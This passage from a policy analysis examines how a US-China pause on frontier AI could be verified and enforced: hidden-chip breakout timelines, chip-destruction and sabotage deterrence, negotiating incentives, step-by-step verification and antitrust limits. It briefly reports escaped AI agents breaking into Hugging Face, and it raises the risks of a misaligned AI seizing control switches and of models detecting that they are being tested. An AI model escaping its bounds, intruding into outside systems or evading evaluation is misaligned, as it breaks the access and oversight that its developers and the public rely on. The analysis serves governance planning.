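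In every version Gan tests that has a window at all, the window is still shorter after two years than at the start. Negotiators could account for this in a treaty by tightening the detection deadline each year or by scheduling a joint restart before the window becomes too short.

### Hidden chips and Plan A's decade

These calculations assume that the cheating state uses its whole national programme, which inspectors would very probably detect. Plan A considers a smaller secret project on undeclared chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its compute and trained the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A comment written for the AI Futures Project under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives a hidden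 project about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040, and puts the chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously weakened at about 50 percent.

The agreement begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, but the project estimates that a hidden effort would need about a decade to get there, because it would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a year's work would take the hidden effort about five and a half years. If speed is proportional to compute, it would take 30 years. The estimate of a decade falls between the two, before allowing for what the hidden effort could learn from others.

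Plan A requires laboratories to publish their algorithms, and the AI Futures Project itself expects about two thirds of algorithmic progress to reach hidden projects. The simple catch-up formula roughly shows how much this matters. The table starts from the 12-month case above and scales down the rival's own research in proportion to the square root of its chips. It shows how many months the rival needs to reach the paused frontier, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

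| Share of its chips that the rival uses in secret | Copies at the usual rate | Copies half as fast | Copies nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 16 | 30 |
| 15% | 18 | 27 | 76 |
| 1.5% | 26 | 43 | 241 |

A project on 1.5 percent of the chips needs only about twice as long as the full national programme if it copies at the usual rate, but 20 years if it copies nothing. The first figure is probably too low, because a project with so few chips could not test and use everything that others published. But with stolen weights, it could reach the frontier almost at once. Plan A's decade therefore depends at least as much on guarding weights and dangerous algorithms as on finding the last few chips.

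The tracing estimate may also be optimistic. Epoch AI's data identify the corporate owners of only about 78 percent of frontier chips. Governments could do better with access to manufacturers' records, but if 15 percent stayed hidden, the project would do its own research more than three times as fast.

In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project above 70 percent and thinks most AI chips fail after about five years. A project that couldn't replace its chips would then run out of them halfway through the decade. The commenter would also dismantle chip factories so that a secret AI would have few computers and robots to take over. A co-author of the scenario replies that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would matter more in that world, since nobody else would have AI to match it. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on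 whether the hidden AI could do serious harm before it built factories that satellites would notice.

### Restarting and sanctions

A government that discovers a breakout has four main ways to respond. The table compares them and lists signs, visible before any crisis, that a response would probably fail.

| Response | How soon it could work | Main weakness | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart frontier development | Almost at once, if chips and saved models are ready | Ends the pause and renews the danger | Rehearsals take longer than the response window allows |
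| Impose sanctions | Months or years | The cheat can carry on with the chips it has | The target stockpiles chips and spare parts |
| Destroy chips built under the agreement | Hours or days | Leaves algorithms and hidden chips | A side refuses to let its rival test the switches |
| Sabotage the secret project | Hours or days, once someone has found it | Could start a war | Projects move underground or into cities |

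In Gan's game, the leader responds to cheating by restarting development, and each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. A leader that expects to rely on this threat therefore has to keep a development team and its models ready during the pause, which makes it look as though it is preparing to cheat. Joint inspection of these preparations would reduce the suspicion. The threat also works poorly against a small hidden project, because restarting produces new advances that the project can copy.

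Sanctions are less dangerous but too slow to stop a breakout on their own. United Nations sanctions on Iran returned only in September 2025, six years after the country began to exceed the limits of its nuclear deal. A response that slow would be useless if states had less than a year to act. Sanctions could still discourage cheating if they took effect automatically, and they could stop a small project from replacing worn-out chips. They are most useful early, when a government has broken a rule on declarations or access but has not yet trained anything dangerous.

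### Destroying chips built under the agreement

Plan A's main protection against the deal collapsing is mutually assured compute destruction, as the AI Futures Project calls it. Each side could disable the other's new data centres with switches it holds, or destroy them at their sites in third countries without killing anyone. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that Kokotajlo aims to return everyone to roughly where they were before the deal, without the extra compute that would speed up a renewed race.

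The threat is supposed to deter cheating because it is mutual. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that either side can destroy the other's compute if it is willing to lose its own. A country planning a breakout on its declared chips would know that it could lose them within hours. The threat is a much weaker deterrent to a country with hidden chips, because those chips would survive while its rival's new data centres would not.

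Nobody can destroy the banned algorithms that companies would have published under the agreement. Forethought also expects that over the 2030s more companies and countries will acquire the means to race dangerously fast, so the destruction would have to cover all of them. If chips do fail after about five years, few of those made before the deal would still work in 2038, and destroying the newer ones would leave the world with far less compute than it had in 2029. That would slow a race further, but it would also shut down hospitals, banks and factories that had come to depend on AI.

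Leaders would know this, and might hesitate until it was too late to act. They could make the threat more believable by starting small, for example by disabling one data centre for each week that a violation went unexplained. Switches that temporarily disable chips would suit this better than bombs, because a government could undo a mistake. But a hacker or a misaligned AI might also learn to use any switch that a rival can use.

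### Threatening sabotage without an agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Countries would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would deter each of them from trying. They might begin with cyberattacks and move to strikes on data centres if those failed. The think tank IAPS, in its review of the argument, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says the strikes could also hit the power supply.

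The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, which nobody can fail to notice. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must know how close the rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies this as the weak point. The last steps towards superintelligence might consist of better algorithms running in a data centre that looks the same from outside. American intelligence was wrong about the Soviet bomb even with years of evidence about mines and reactors.

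Imperfect knowledge of a rival's projects may still be enough to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough, and a government whose project failed would lose a great deal of money and secrecy. But a state that expects to lose everything if its rival succeeds will not be satisfied with stopping a third of such attempts. It will be tempted to attack any project it is unsure about, including harmless ones.

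*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* makes a similar objection using game theory. It argues that the threats never settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Because neither side knows what will provoke an attack, miscalculation becomes more likely. A country might also respond to an attack on its data centres by striking something else, and the exchange could escalate into the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

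Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, countries will threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so it is sensible to make the threats more predictable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest agreeing on an escalation ladder, so that each side knows which response to expect, and placing data centres far from cities, so that a strike kills fewer people.

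Recent history supports both the prediction and the worry. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a wider war began eight months later. Unlike Iran, the United States and China can both strike back with nuclear weapons, which makes each more reluctant to attack the other's data centres and makes any attack far more dangerous. Cyberattacks carry less risk of war, but they may delay a project by only weeks if its owners have copies of the model and spare chips.

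The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* questions whether fear can restrain the race. It argues that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. States will therefore race even if catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. This is a strong argument against relying on the danger of AI alone to deter anyone, but a weaker one against deterrence by sabotage, which takes away the prize. A state that expects rivals to destroy its project has little to gain by starting one openly, though it has strong reason to start one in secret.

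The threat of sabotage encourages secrecy, which is its most serious drawback for alignment. A country that fears sabotage will bury its data centres, scatter its chips and hide its progress, all of which make later inspections harder. It also has no reason to share safety research with a rival that is looking for ways to break its models. An agreement with inspections gives each side more warning and a wider choice of responses. Sabotage could still serve as a last resort if the agreement failed, but only against a project that someone had found.

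## Bringing governments to an agreement

Inspections and deadlines for responding to a breakout are useful only if governments accept them. The United States and China would have different reasons to do so, mainly because the United States is ahead in AI.

### What each side wants

A rough calculation shows how much a country's position in the race matters. Suppose a government values winning at 1, losing at 0.2, a catastrophe at 0, and sharing advanced AI with its rival at 0.6, halfway between winning and losing. If an agreement still carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, it is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Racing is worth (1 − *R*) × (0.2 + 0.8*q*), where *q* is the government's chance of winning and *R* is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe. The table shows the value of *R* above which the agreement is the better choice. The last column assumes a 25 percent chance that the rival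 cheats and wins, which lowers the value of the agreement to 0.45.

| Chance of winning a race | Risk needed if the rival complies | Risk needed if the rival may cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 80% | 36% | 46% |
| 95% | 44% | 53% |

The values are invented, but a government that is more confident of winning a race must see more risk in it before it will sign an agreement. Each government acts on its own estimates, so if both believe they have an 80 percent chance of winning, both will refuse unless they put the risk above 36 percent. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates are only 5 to 10 percent.

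In September, President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). Someone who believes that has no reason to give up a lead for safety. A shrinking lead or stronger evidence of misalignment could change that. Washington is also worried about a more immediate threat, cyberattacks using Chinese models. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the American lead the best defence against these "dangerous" models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An agreement that made China control them would give Washington something it already wants.

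Because China is behind, it should welcome an enforced tie, provided that the tie is real. If both countries stopped where they are, the United States would keep the stronger models and about seven times as much compute. China would be agreeing to stay second, which is roughly how Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. A ceiling that Chinese developers could soon reach, like the one in Plan A, would be easier to accept. Chinese leaders would also want proof that the US government could hold American companies to the ceiling.

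### What other countries could gain or block

Most countries have no chance of winning the race, so they have the most to gain from an agreement and the least to give up. The exceptions are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make chips or chipmaking tools. They would lose sales if an agreement limited chip production, and any of them could undermine it by supplying a country that hadn't joined. They would probably want compensation or a guaranteed share of the permitted sales.

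Taiwan also has reason to worry that the United States would make concessions over Taiwan to get a deal with China. When Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi warned him to handle the Taiwan question carefully, and Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither leader linked this to AI, but a government with that fear might cooperate less with the inspectors who need to count chips at TSMC's factories.

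Smaller countries would also like a say in the rules. China supports them in principle, since its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The ministry is also willing to talk directly with Washington. Two governments could settle technical limits much faster than the United Nations, but other countries will be slow to join an agreement they didn't help write. Access to AI services would give them a reason to join.

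### What the companies asked for

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world had no tools for slowing AI research if automation sped it up. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained more broadly about slow governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

On 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", days after OpenAI disclosed that its escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. The number of signatures later rose to 1,324, according to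 Willison's weblog.

The signatories asked Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to pause, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they proposed no limit, date or treaty. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went a little further the next day, saying he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios.

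Critics asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the companies "could just stop". OpenAI paused frontier training in August, so a company can act alone, though Gan's model suggests that it gains little if its rivals keep racing. The signatories conceded that no company or country would slow down unilaterally, so they wanted tools that could show everyone else had slowed down too.

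The US government had already shown that it could hold back a model. Earlier that summer, according to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Few published rules governed these decisions, which affected only who could use a finished model. A company that can't release one model can still train the next.

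### From rejection to a hotline

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, and Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China. Both governments rejected the idea. Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) adds that he insisted on keeping the American lead over China.

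Trump thought Amodei's warnings were meant to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called them "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). An American company is therefore poorly placed to persuade either government to accept a slowdown. Each government would find it harder to dismiss evidence gathered by its own scientists.

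Less than two weeks later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to talk. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same two measures but called the technology "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense. Because the term now has both meanings, a treaty to prevent superintelligence would have to begin by defining it.

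Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments have not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

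In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The main AI result Bessent reported was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. He first said this covered "any" military decision by AI, then only "major" operations. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the military pledge, although Xi did say that AI should always remain under human control. Neither account describes an exchange of testing methods. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither Bessent nor Xinhua used that phrase.

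The US-China dialogue on AI includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes, and after the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The first session took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives officials a regular occasion to meet, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could stop the AI talks too. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

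### Steps that need less trust

Governments that aren't ready for limits can start with smaller steps, each of which tests whether a more demanding one could work. The table lists five in order of the trust they require.

| Step | What each government provides | What success would prove | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Warnings about accidents with its own models | It will admit some failures | Incidents that it hides or that its companies miss |
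| Shared evaluations | Test methods, then results on open-weight models | Both measure dangerous abilities in the same way | What unreleased models can do |
| Joint verification research | Engineers, chips and a test site | Which inspection tools work, and which secrets they expose | Whether inspectors could enter real sites |
| Declarations of compute | A list of its chips and data centres | The list matches what the other side already knows | Undeclared chips |
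| Limits | A slower pace of development | It will give up progress to keep an agreement | Whether it will do so for years |

A report is the best evidence of good faith when the other government already knew about the incident from its own intelligence, because it can then check whether the report was honest and prompt. But governments can report only what they know, and companies may learn of an incident first. Hugging Face detected the July break-in and told the police days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own tests. Washington and Beijing would therefore first have to require companies to report incidents to their own governments. They could also agree on a simple trigger for reports, such as any case of a model entering an outside computer system without permission.

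The Chinese and American governments could run shared evaluations by both testing the same open-weight models, such as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and America's Ergo, so neither would have to reveal a secret model. If the results differed, the testers could find out why before the governments had to rely on such tests in an agreement. The testers would have to be careful with tests for biological weapons, since a detailed list of what a model must not explain would be useful to someone trying to make such a weapon.

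Joint verification research is close to what the July signatories requested. American and Chinese engineers could build a small data centre in which one team tries to hide a training run and the other tries to find it using power sensors and network taps. A useful precedent is the 1958 meeting in Geneva, where scientists from eight countries, on both sides of the Cold War, met to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Later data showed that underground tests were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and the 1963 treaty left those tests out. Joint research on AI could likewise show, before anyone signs an agreement, which limits inspectors can check.

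A declaration of compute can be useful even before inspectors visit, because a rival can check it against what it already knows. Suppose a government leaves a tenth of its data centres off the list, and its rival knows the locations of a random 20 of them all. The chance that at least one of the 20 is missing from the list is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The real chance is lower, because a government will hide the sites its rival is least likely to know about. But it can't be sure which sites its rival has found, so it risks being caught with every site it omits.

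The first limit could be a trial, such as stopping all large training runs at declared sites for a month. This would gain almost no time for alignment, but it would show whether companies comply, whether inspectors can get in, and how many false alarms the inspectors have to deal with.

The main drawback of going step by step is the time it takes. If each step took a year and began only when the previous one had finished, a trial limit would start in late 2030. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks that a model will probably have trained its own successor by late 2028. Governments should therefore begin verification research at once, alongside incident reports, rather than start the steps in order of how much trust they require. Verification research takes the longest and commits nobody to a limit. Leaders may also treat the talks as an achievement in themselves. If a year passes and governments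 still haven't agreed what should trigger the incident channel, or their engineers have tested no equipment together, the talks are probably not making progress towards limits.

### Antitrust and the power to impose limits

American AI companies would risk breaking the law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, usually prohibits competitors from jointly limiting what they produce, and a concern for safety is a poor defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Courts could treat a joint promise to delay training the same way.

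The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American law generally lets companies lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition, so the July statement is probably protected, but a private deal to act on it would not be.

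Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for sharing test results or alignment research, which restricts competition very little. But it would be a weak basis for a slowdown, because private plaintiffs could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers a stronger basis, since it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the president has sponsored. The safest route is a law that imposes the limits, because companies that obey it need not make a deal with their rivals.

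Congress has not passed a law to slow AI development. Of the three main proposals before it in December 2026, the draft SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to a slowdown, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is at least as long as the whole race lasts in Gan's model.

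Officials would also need a measure of capability growth that stays accurate even if models can detect that they are being tested. An American limit on its own would use up the country's lead, but Congress could prevent this by having the limit take effect only once inspectors confirm that China has accepted an equivalent one. Such a law would also help in negotiations by showing Beijing that an American president could make companies comply. A treaty would bind the United States more firmly than an executive agreement, but it needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. A president can make an executive agreement without those votes, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal.

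### Are the companies seeking protection from rivals?

Some critics reasonably suspect that large AI companies want regulation because it would keep out smaller competitors. If safety audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on audits, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Companies also tend to take positions on openness that suit their businesses. Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone, backed a letter in favour of open-weight models a few days before the July statement. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, did not sign that letter and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would protect its own products as well as the American lead.

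Yet a limit on frontier training would be an odd way to shut out competitors, because it holds back the leading companies first and gives everyone else time to catch up. The signatories also came from several rival companies, and not all of them took their employer's position. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

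Legislators don't need to determine why a company supports pacing, because how much a rule protects incumbents depends on how they write it. Requiring every developer to hold a licence, on terms that the largest companies helped to write, would protect incumbents a great deal. They would gain little protection from a limit that applies only above a very high level of compute, with public standards and no fixed list of approved companies. If a company supports pacing in general but opposes every version that would restrict its own next model, critics are probably right to doubt its motives.

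### Does a crisis have to come first?

The events of 2026 somewhat support the view that governments will accept limits only after a disaster. A break-in at Hugging Face, a public resignation and warnings from the heads of the leading laboratories led to a dialogue and a hotline, but both governments still rejected a slowdown. If warnings this strong did not lead to limits, more reports and letters may not either.

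But how governments respond to a crisis also depends on the work done before it. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a treaty that would ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Soviet Union refused. Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and in July negotiators needed less than two weeks to finish a test-ban treaty much like the one the Soviet Union had refused. The crisis probably made agreement possible, but the negotiators could move quickly because they already had a draft and five years of technical work to draw on.

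Without preparation, an AI crisis could easily make the race worse. If a Chinese model disabled an American power grid, Washington might respond with a total chip embargo and a crash programme to build a stronger model. Bessent already treats Chinese cyberattacks as a reason to stay ahead. A crisis might also come too late to help. In Gan's model, most of the danger falls in the last few months of the race, which leaves no time to design inspection equipment or argue about definitions.

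Governments may never use what they prepare. The test-ban draft would have gone unused if the Soviet Union had not changed its mind. But preparing costs little compared with what either country spends on AI, and neither government has to believe in a slowdown to pay for it. The United States could fund the verification research to catch chip smugglers, and China could join it to find out how much American inspectors would see.
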